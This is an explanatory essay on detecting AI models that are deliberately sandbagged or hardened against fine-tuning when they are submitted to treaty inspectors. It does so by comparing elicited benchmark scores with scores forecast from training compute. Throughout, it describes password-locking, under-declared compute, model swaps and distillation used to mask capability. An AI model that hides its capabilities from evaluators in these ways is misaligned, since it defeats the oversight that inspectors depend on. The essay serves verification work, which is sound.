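# Flagging a submitted AI model that performs worse than its training compute predicts

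## What the check compares and what a shortfall could mean

The amount of compute used to train an AI model roughly predicts how well it will do on tests. An inspector who suspects that a model's owner wants it to look weak could use this prediction as a check. The inspector would estimate the model's score from its training compute, test the model, and see whether the actual score falls too far below the estimate.

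Suppose two states sign a treaty that limits how capable their AI models may become, and one of them hands a model to the other's inspectors. The state declares that it used 5 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about the same figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. On the inspectors' tests, the model does about as well as models trained with a hundredth as many operations. The training may have gone badly, or the state may have taught the model to fail. The party that hands over the model is the submitter, the model is the submission, and the party that tests it without trusting the submitter is the inspector.

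### Expected score and elicited performance

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. To train it, the developer feeds in text cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Processing each token takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the total, called the training compute, grows with parameters multiplied by tokens. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute varies so widely between models that it makes sense to compare it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The hundredfold gap in the example is two orders of magnitude.

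When researchers train a series of models, each larger and on more text than the last, prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. This pattern is called a scaling law. A developer can fit the curve to small models and forecast a large model's error before paying to train it. An inspector cares less about prediction error than about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that a tester can mark, such as exam questions or programming problems. These scores also tend to rise with compute, but less smoothly.

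The expected score is what an honest model with the same compute, date and kind of developer would get. The inspector estimates it from a reference class, a set of models the inspector assumes are honest. Their scores will not all fall on the forecast line, and their scatter around it is the residual spread. A submission somewhat below the line is unremarkable if many honest models fall as far below it.

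The other number comes from testing, and it depends a good deal on the tester. The same model can score differently if the tester words the instruction better, gives it access to a tool such as a code interpreter, or fine-tunes it (trains it further on a small set of examples, which changes its parameters). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation as techniques for recovering a model's true capability level, whatever the cause of the underperformance. The elicited performance is the best score the inspector reaches with these techniques.

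The shortfall is the expected score minus the elicited performance. With invented figures, an expected score of 70% and an elicited performance of 45% give a shortfall of 25 percentage points. The significance of a 25-point gap depends on how hard the benchmark is, so it helps to restate the gap as the factor by which training compute would have to shrink to explain it. If honest models that score 45% typically took 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and the submitted model's declared compute is 100 times that, the compute-equivalent shortfall is 100. An inspector can then compare the gap with other quantities in the same unit, such as the likely error in the declared compute.

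### Sandbagged and hardened submissions

Taylor and colleagues use "sandbagging" to mean that a model conceals its true capabilities. The submitter may have trained the model to score below its ability, or the model may do so on its own. The simplest way to build a sandbagging model is password-locking, in which the developer trains the model to give weak answers unless the prompt contains a secret string. An inspector without the string sees only the weak answers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an attack on a treaty, in which a state submits a locked model expecting that no known evaluation will reveal its hidden capabilities.

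Sandbagging can also arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention developers who try to delete a dangerous capability with a shallow method that only suppresses it, and developers who train a model not to refuse openly and end up with one that gives poor answers instead. Finding hidden capability therefore does not by itself show that the submitter was dishonest.

A hardened submission is a model that somebody has altered so that further training by the inspector does not easily bring out or restore a capability. The capability may still be in the parameters, behind a lock that fine-tuning does not open. Harack and colleagues suggest in a footnote that further training would have nothing to amplify if the lock left no hint of the capability in the model's answers, and they call this an open area of investigation. Alternatively, the developer may have removed the capability and made it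 hard to relearn, in which case the submission really is weak. A careful developer might do this before publishing a model so that nobody can retrain it for harm, but a dishonest submitter might also do it to a copy and keep the original.

The comparison with compute is most useful when fine-tuning fails to undo the sandbagging. If fine-tuning works, the model's score rises towards the expected level, and the inspector sees the capability directly and has little need for a forecast. Taylor and colleagues found that one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in every sandbagging model they tested, although they warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag for other reasons. If the submitted model has been hardened against fine-tuning, its score stays low, and the forecast from compute may be the only sign that it is underperforming.

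### Rival explanations of a shortfall

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) uses a small mathematical model to build a statistical test that distinguishes sandbagging from genuine incompetence. A real submission could also fall short for other reasons.

- The compute figure is wrong. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the case of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. An inspector who counts chip activity would credit that model with half as much compute again as its training used, and would expect too high a score. A submitter might also inflate the figure on purpose. If it has trained a second model in secret, booking those chip-hours to the declared run hides them.
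- The training run was poor. Software faults, bad data or an inexperienced team can waste much of a large budget.
- The developer used older methods. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a unit of compute, improves quickly, and Scher and colleagues expect models trained at a given scale to become more capable, potentially much more, as algorithms and data improve. A team that works with the recipes of a few years ago will fall short of a forecast based on this year's models.
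- The model is a specialist. A developer who spent the compute on protein sequences, or on one language, has no reason to expect good marks on a general benchmark.
- The developer filtered the data. Someone who leaves virology papers out of the training text, so that the model never learns the subject, will produce a low score in virology and ordinary scores elsewhere. This is a safety measure, and from a distance it looks like selective sandbagging.
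- The inspector's elicitation was weak. Scher and Thiergart list a lack of resources, a lack of access and techniques that nobody has yet discovered among the reasons why evaluators miss a model's highest level of capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* separates black-box testing, which uses only the model's outputs, from white-box testing, which examines its internal activity, and from methods that train the model further. External testers often do not get the access that the latter two require.
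- The submission is sandbagged.
- The submission is hardened.
- The submitter handed over a different and smaller model. The declared run took place and produced what the forecast predicts, and that model is still at home.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and their effects on compute multiply. In the hundredfold shortfall, for example, repeated calculation might account for a factor of 1.5, dated methods for a factor of 3 and a clumsy training run for a factor of 2 (the last two figures are invented). Together they explain a factor of 9 and leave a factor of about 11 unexplained. An inspector who tested each explanation alone against the whole gap would reject all three and overstate how much remained for deception to explain.

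The explanations also differ in what they imply about the submitter. If the training run went poorly, the methods were old, the purpose was narrow or the data was filtered, the submitter may have nothing better than the model it submitted. If the elicitation was weak or the model is sandbagged, the submitted model can do more than the tests found. If the submitter swapped in a different model, or submitted a hardened copy and kept the original intact, the stronger model is elsewhere, and further work on the submitted one will not reveal it. A flag means that the shortfall is too large to accept without further inquiry. Because the size of the shortfall does not distinguish these cases, a flag is a reason to investigate and not in itself a finding of deception.

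### Why test scores are not enough

Harack and colleagues point out that users often keep discovering new capabilities for months after a model's release. They conclude that an evaluation can only give a lower bound on what a model can do. That is acceptable for many purposes, but inspectors enforcing a treaty that limits capability need an upper bound, and whoever submits the model has every reason to make it score low.

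More testing of the same kind helps only so far, because every score depends on how the model behaves during the test. Training compute does not depend on that behaviour, and it leaves traces in chips, electricity and time. Harack and colleagues argue that because compute is a physical asset, verifiable controls are easier to place on it than on data or algorithms. If the inspector can establish how much compute was used without relying on the submitter's word, the forecast becomes a second line of evidence that no password or trained-in failure can alter. The forecast can then reveal a suspiciously low score. But it only estimates what honest developers usually get, with a spread around it, so it cannot supply the missing upper bound either.

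One objection to the check is that a treaty with reliable compute figures could limit compute alone. Scher and colleagues propose roughly this in an agreement led by the United States and China, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Harack and colleagues likewise suggest capping model size somewhat below the smallest model that could pose a significant threat, as one answer to password-locked submissions. Such a cap is simpler than the check and probably more robust while it holds. But better algorithms keep raising the capability that a permitted run can produce, so somebody still has to measure the models. Scher and Thiergart call evaluations a more direct measure of progress in capabilities than compute thresholds. The check is most useful in an agreement that combines compute thresholds with evaluations,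 or that permits large runs only if the resulting models stay below some level of ability.

### Proposals for inspecting models

Scher and Thiergart give the fullest treatment of states testing one another's models. They make it one of three goals for verification, along with locating AI chips and confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. They argue that evaluating a rival's models could ease a race by building trust that everyone is keeping an agreement to move slowly. For this to work, they say, the inspector must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the evaluation must measure what it is meant to measure.

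They would meet the first two conditions with trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a chip that run only code both parties have approved. Such an environment could compute a fingerprint of the model's parameters and compare it with the fingerprint of the model that the declared training run produced. A match would rule out a swapped model. They consider the method nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but doubt that existing chips would withstand attack by a determined state. They regard the third condition as a long scientific project. Part of it is to prove that an evaluation has brought out enough of a model's capability even if the developer, or the model, is sandbagging. They estimate that this part would take one to five years, and say it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Comparing performance with training compute would contribute modestly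 to this part, and would also give some protection against a swapped model where the fingerprints are missing or doubtful.

Governments are not close to adopting such a check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international agency with powers of inspection as an eventual goal, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a template for inspection agreements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanisms for verification between the two countries and describes them as varying in maturity. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation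 and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not require either side to hand over a model. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to permit some independent testing under a declaration called the Paris call, but the American and Chinese governments have not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

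No inspectorate is known to run the full comparison between expected and measured scores. The nearest published suggestion is a remark by Harack and colleagues about password-locked models. They write that inspectors with full access might run the submitter's training algorithm on other data known to be sound to work out its scaling laws, because knowing the algorithm's true capability curve might expose sandbagging. This would yield a forecast specific to the submitter's methods and remove the doubt about whether those methods are simply old. It would also require the submitter to hand over its training code and the inspector to pay for a series of training runs. A forecast based on other developers' models requires much less access but is less precise. The parts it needs already exist separately, in work on accounting for chip use, regressions of benchmark scores on compute, and experiments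 on eliciting hidden capabilities.

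## Establishing the training compute and data behind the submission

Anyone who knows how many parameters a language model has, and how many tokens its developer trained it on, can estimate the training compute in one line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those that take part in processing each token), and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. With 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

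The formula ignores some operations, mainly those that relate the tokens of a text to one another, whose number grows with the length of the text. This matters little in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed count 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

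An inspector who has the weights, the file that contains the model's parameters, can count N. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, the formula should include only the active parameters. Tramel's (2026) table of open-weight models lists xAI's Grok-1 as having 314 billion parameters but using 79 billion per token, so using the total would overstate its compute fourfold. Alan D. Thompson, who publishes estimates for several hundred models on LifeArchitect.ai, notes that the two counts can differ by about tenfold.

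The inspector cannot read the number of training tokens, D, from the weights. Anyone can download Grok-1, yet Tramel lists its training tokens as undisclosed. The inspector also cannot work out D from the parameter count, N, because developers choose very different ratios between the two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to estimate compute under the EU's AI Act, include worked examples of small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens (about 870 tokens per parameter), and another has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens (60,000 per parameter). The submitter therefore has to declare D, or the inspector has to infer it from how long the chips ran.

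D also counts repeated text every time the model processes it. In one of the European Commission's examples, the model processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion in total. The same model trained on 10 trillion different tokens would have the same C and would probably know much more. An inspector should therefore ask how much distinct text the developer used and what was in it, as well as how many tokens the model processed.

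### Compute that the formula misses

The formula describes pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Later stages can add a lot of capability with little compute, or use a lot of compute that a count of training tokens doesn't include.

In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts uses compute even when the developer discards most of them. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the total.

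Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Since about September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods have let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, by Epoch's rough estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still beat it on many tasks. For such a model, a nearly accurate compute declaration could still lead the inspector to expect much too low a score. The inspector therefore needs to know what post-training the submitted model received, and to compare it with models that received similar post-training.

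Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data unless the data is public. Rejected samples count too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 is included. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out of their definition, partly because it is hard to tell which text in a dataset is synthetic or which model produced it. Two honest developers could therefore declare different figures for the same run, depending on which definition they used.

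Distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, creates a larger gap because the Commission does not count the compute that trained the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore score well above what its declared compute predicts. A dishonest submitter could sandbag it down to the expected score, and the inspector would find no shortfall.

A similar problem arises when a submitted model was built from an earlier one. If a developer continues training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the earlier compute belongs in the total, and the Commission includes it, but a submitter might declare only the last stage. Pruning, or deleting parameters from a trained model, also makes N misleading. Suppose a submitter cuts the 400-billion-parameter model above to 100 billion parameters and trains it on another 500 billion tokens. The formula, applied to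 the submitted weights and the latest run, gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute that went into the model.

Even with full disclosure, the compute total depends on the counting rule. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP, although they admit that this could help a developer hide compute. The Commission's rule on combined weights gives 10^26 FLOP. The inspector can use either rule, provided they apply it to both the submission and the reference class.

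### Estimates from chips, running time and power

The second way to estimate compute requires no knowledge of the model. The inspector multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved (utilisation). The Commission lists a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At 40% utilisation, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run would take about 25 million chip-hours, or 64 days on the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

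Utilisation is usually the most uncertain input. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, so without the logs, an inspector's compute estimate could vary threefold. The number format matters too, since chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues found that when developers disclose the details, the two methods differ by a factor of two at most, even with some of the inputs guessed.

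The Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they document their assumptions and judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. This tolerance is meant for honest developers, so an inspector can't use it to decide how far to trust a hostile submitter.

As another cross-check, Erben and colleagues suggest inferring chip-hours from the energy used during training, but they give no accuracy for the result, and the inspector would still have to estimate utilisation. Power readings also provide little information about what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify workloads from power use when a state is trying to disguise them.

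When developers publish too little for any of these methods, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method is useful for market research but not for this check, because it infers compute from the scores that the inspector doubts. A sandbagged model would appear to have used little compute, so its low scores would look normal.

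### Why under-declaring defeats the check

How much these errors matter depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. Researchers often measure this slope in logits, where the logit of a score p is ln(p/(1−p)). Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, 2026) estimated a rise of 0.789 logits for each tenfold increase in compute. The table applies that slope to a model whose true compute predicts a score of 70%. The scores in it were calculated for this section, not taken from the paper.

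| Error in compute | Where an error of this size could come from | Expected score if compute is overstated | Expected score if compute is understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Roughly the margin allowed by the European Commission | 72% | 68% |
| 2 times | Largest gap between the chip and parameter methods, per Erben and colleagues | 75% | 65% |
| 5 times | Upper end of the error in Epoch AI's estimates from scores | 80% | 57% |
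| 10 times | Deliberate misstatement | 84% | 51% |

Ordinary estimation error moves the expected score by about five points or less, which an inspector can allow for. Deliberate misstatement is more serious because a submitter who declares a tenth of the true compute lowers the expected score from 70% to about 51%, and can then sandbag the model by about 19 points without showing any shortfall.

Comparing the submitter's own figures with each other offers little protection. Erben and colleagues propose asking developers for both a chip-based and a parameter-based estimate of training compute, and treating a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that this would not detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates and can make them agree.

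The inspector needs a lower bound on the training compute from a source the submitter does not control. Suppose the submitter declares 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the elicited performance is 52%, about the score expected for that much compute. If the inspector can show that the run took at least 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the expected score is at least 65%, and the model is at least 13 points short whatever the submitter declares.

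Much of the available evidence gives only an upper bound on training compute. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but Erben and colleagues point out that this only limits how large the training run could have been. The customer may have used the chips for something else. Rental records are also weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, and presumably very weak evidence when both answer to the state under inspection. Public records are also incomplete. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total capacity.

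The most promising way to establish the submission's training compute is probably to account for everything the chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which each data centre records its chips' activities, and inspectors verify the entries by re-running some of the declared work. They designed it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run, but it would also make under-declaring harder. If a submitter declares only a tenth of a run that took 25 million chip-hours, it has to explain the other 22.5 million some other way. The agreement would have to let inspectors attribute unexplained chip-hours to the submission before those hours could count towards a lower bound on its training compute.

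Such a registry would cover only the chips that inspectors know about. The re-running would need a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to arrange. They are more optimistic about interviews and whistleblowers, which have strong precedents in other agreements. An engineer who worked on the training run could reveal that it lasted three months rather than ten days.

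### GPT-4.5 and the cost of a bad compute figure

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Based on one estimate of its training compute, it would look like a candidate for flagging, even though OpenAI had no reason to make it look weak.

Mertens and colleagues estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, using parameter and token counts from Thompson's site because OpenAI had published neither. They then compared GPT-4.5 with Meta's much older Llama 2 70B. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, GPT-4.5 performed 1.3 logits worse. At their slope for performance against compute, that gap is equivalent to using about 44 times less compute.

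Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 62 times less than the figure used in the regression. Substituting Epoch's estimate and changing nothing else turns the 1.3-logit deficit into a surplus of about 0.1. But Epoch derived its estimate from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so using it would make the model look roughly normal even if it had underperformed.

Hardware evidence avoids this circularity. In a breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would explain between 0.7 and 1.2 of the 1.3-logit shortfall. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at their full 8-bit speed would reach only about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The hardware estimate could be too low, because it draws on satellite images of a single Microsoft site in Arizona,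 while OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, said the company had to train across several clusters. Still, most of the apparent shortfall could plausibly come from a compute figure that is too high.

Thompson's method may help explain why his figures lead to such a high estimate. He starts from a parameter count and multiplies it by an assumed ratio to get the number of tokens. Unless he later corrects the token figure, an error in the parameter count enters the compute estimate twice, so a threefold overestimate of parameters becomes a ninefold overestimate of compute. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model and the calculation used its total parameters, that would inflate the estimate further.

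Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. The main patterns held when they repeated their analysis without the 16 models that relied on the estimates. An inspector with a single submission cannot exclude it because its estimate is uncertain, and would need the chip records before flagging a shortfall like GPT-4.5's.

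## Predicting a score from compute

Once the inspector has trustworthy figures for parameters, training tokens and compute, it can forecast a benchmark score in two steps. It first estimates how accurately the model should predict text, then how many test questions a model with that accuracy, or with that much compute, should answer correctly. The evidence is much better for the first step than for the second.

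### From compute to loss

Researchers measure prediction error as loss. They take the probability that the model gave to each token in a text, based on the tokens before it, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven.

The best-known formula for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss L with

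L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on limited text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

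For the model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens from the previous section, the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 1.82. (This figure and the other predicted losses below are this section's calculations.) Dividing both N and D by ten, which divides compute by a hundred, raises the predicted loss only to 1.95. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in compute, so the inspector has to measure loss precisely.

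Two models with the same compute can also have different losses. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Both used between 5 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

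As a rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often go far beyond this ratio because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The European Commission's example, with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, is an extreme case. It used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the formula predicts a loss of 2.18. A model that followed the 20-token rule would reach the same loss with about a twentieth of the compute. An inspector who looked only at total compute could mistake this design choice for a twentyfold compute-equivalent shortfall. Entering the parameter count (N) and token count (D) into the formula separately avoids this mistake.

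The formula becomes less reliable far from the models used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that when the formula was used to predict larger runs from smaller ones, its errors grew with the gap in compute. The 400-billion-parameter example is 25 times the size of the largest models in the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues also used one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so their constants do not apply to other developers' models. An inspector would have to refit the formula to its own reference class.

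### Measuring loss on the submission

An inspector who can read the model's output probabilities can measure its loss without asking it any questions. The inspector needs text that was not in the model's training data, preferably written after the training run ended.

Developers split text into tokens differently, so loss per token can't be compared across models. Researchers therefore use bits per byte, which is the total loss over a passage, in base-2 logarithms, divided by the passage's length in bytes. Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.667 bits per byte for Chinchilla and 0.691 for Gopher on a sample of web pages. How models compare also depends on the text. Jurassic-1, a model from another developer, used roughly half as much compute as Chinchilla but predicted mathematics problems and chat logs better. The inspector should therefore use several kinds of text and test the reference class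 on the same ones.

The formula predicts a model's loss at the end of pre-training, but a finished assistant has had further training that rewards good answers. This post-training can make it worse at predicting web text even as it gets better at solving problems, so an honestly submitted assistant can have a higher loss than the formula predicts. To avoid this, the inspector could ask for the base model, which is the checkpoint saved when pre-training ended, and for evidence that the submitted model was built from it.

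A submitter can also raise the loss on purpose, for example by training the model briefly on garbled text. But a submitter who only wants the model to fail at virology doesn't need to make it worse at predicting ordinary text such as newspaper articles. If the loss is normal but the scores are poor, pre-training probably went well, and the inspector should look for the cause in what was done to the model afterward.

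### From compute to a benchmark score

Loss predicts test scores fairly reliably among models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the relationship holds across changes in model size, architecture and tokenizer as long as the pre-training data stays fixed. Different developers train on different data, so an inspector comparing their models may do as well to predict scores directly from compute.

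A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line against log compute eventually fails. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

score = σ(a + b × log10 C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The constant a sets the position of the curve, and b sets its steepness. The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, so the logit of the score rises linearly with log compute. With the slope of 0.789 logits that Mertens and colleagues estimated, a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, but only from 2% to 4% or from 90% to 95%. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the curve starts near 25%, the score expected from guessing.

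*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This method lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks, and it doesn't use compute figures.

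Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto connected such capability measures to compute in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They call their approach observational because it uses models that others have already trained. They collected 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. They extracted a few measures of general capability from the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Within each family, the main measure rose almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). The fitted lines differed between families because some recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently.

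They then fitted sigmoids to 47 models that used at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted how the other 30 would do on harder tasks. The capability measures gave good predictions, and raw training compute gave much worse ones, probably because compute is not comparable across model families. This is a problem for an inspector, because the capability measures are themselves test scores and so are circular in the same way as Epoch AI's compute estimates.

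Ruan and colleagues also express each model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. A compute-equivalent shortfall is the same kind of conversion, and its size also depends on which developer's models the inspector uses for comparison.

### Three sources for the forecast

The inspector can get the curve's constants from the submitter's own smaller models, from a regression over many developers' models, or from a capability boundary, which is a high percentile of the scores reached by models trained with a given amount of compute.

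| Source | Who controls it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The submitter's series of smaller runs | The submitter, unless the inspector repeats the runs | The score this submitter's recipe should reach at full scale |
| Regression over many developers' models | The inspector, although developers supply most of the compute figures | The typical score for a model with the same compute and date |
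| Capability boundary | The inspector, with the same dependence on developers' figures | A score that only the best few percent of models exceed |

Harack and colleagues suggested predicting the score from a series of smaller runs. This source fits the submission most closely, but it is also the easiest to corrupt, because a submitter can train the small models badly to lower the curve and therefore the expected score. To prevent this, the inspector would have to run the training code or watch someone else run it.

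Even an honest series can give a poor forecast, because small models score close to zero on hard tests and their scores show no trend to fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using Delphi, a public series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A standard curve fitted to the models with at most 10^20 FLOP missed that score by 13 percentage points, and including models up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

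The researchers gave the models hints so that small models would score above zero. In one version, the prompt contains the start of a worked solution. In another, it contains the whole solution with some words masked. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the tested model produces. Scores then rise smoothly with both the amount of help and the amount of compute. The researchers fitted one curve to both variables and used it to predict the score without help. With the stronger-model version, the forecast from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP came within 3 points of the true score. In a wider test on several model families and three benchmarks, which used the two prompt-based versions for most families, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

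The Delphi forecast was for a model trained with a thousand times the compute of the largest model in the fit. If the method worked as well at larger scales, which nobody has shown, the inspector could forecast the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run from models of up to 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the previous section's assumptions, the largest of these would take about 25,000 chip-hours, or ten days on 100 H100s. A state could afford that, but getting the submitter's code and data would probably be harder.

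A regression over other developers' models avoids that difficulty, and the submitter has little influence over it. However, it averages over training recipes that get quite different results from the same compute.

### The capability boundary

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high models built on a given amount of compute can score after good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and tested about 2,400 more models themselves. Most of the existing evaluations were of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The models date from 2022 to 2026. They counted only the compute used to pre-train the base model, so every fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B has the same figure.

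Zhang and colleagues then estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with that compute do not exceed, by fitting a sigmoid with an uneven penalty. A model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the penalty, while a model one point below adds 0.02. Minimising the total pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models remain above it. They preferred this to the best score because the best score is often an anomaly. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best version scored 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but note that such isolated high scores can come from leaked test questions or from training aimed at the benchmark.

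At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted curves give these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
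| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To see whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to each of the first three, and tested it on the next one. On average, the share of new models at or below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points. This calibration error does not measure how many points a score forecast is off by. A flat line that ignored compute had an error of 3.6 percentage points, so by this measure compute helped, but not enormously. The curve's error is also about as large as the 2% of models that should lie above it.

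On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, coverage stayed within two points of the target from one period to the next. Instruction following drifted somewhat early on. Mathematics drifted most, and later models repeatedly scored above curves fitted to earlier ones. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Some of that rise probably reflects longer training, because the fit holds parameter count fixed but not compute. An inspector who used an old mathematics curve would still expect far too low a score and could miss a sandbagged model.

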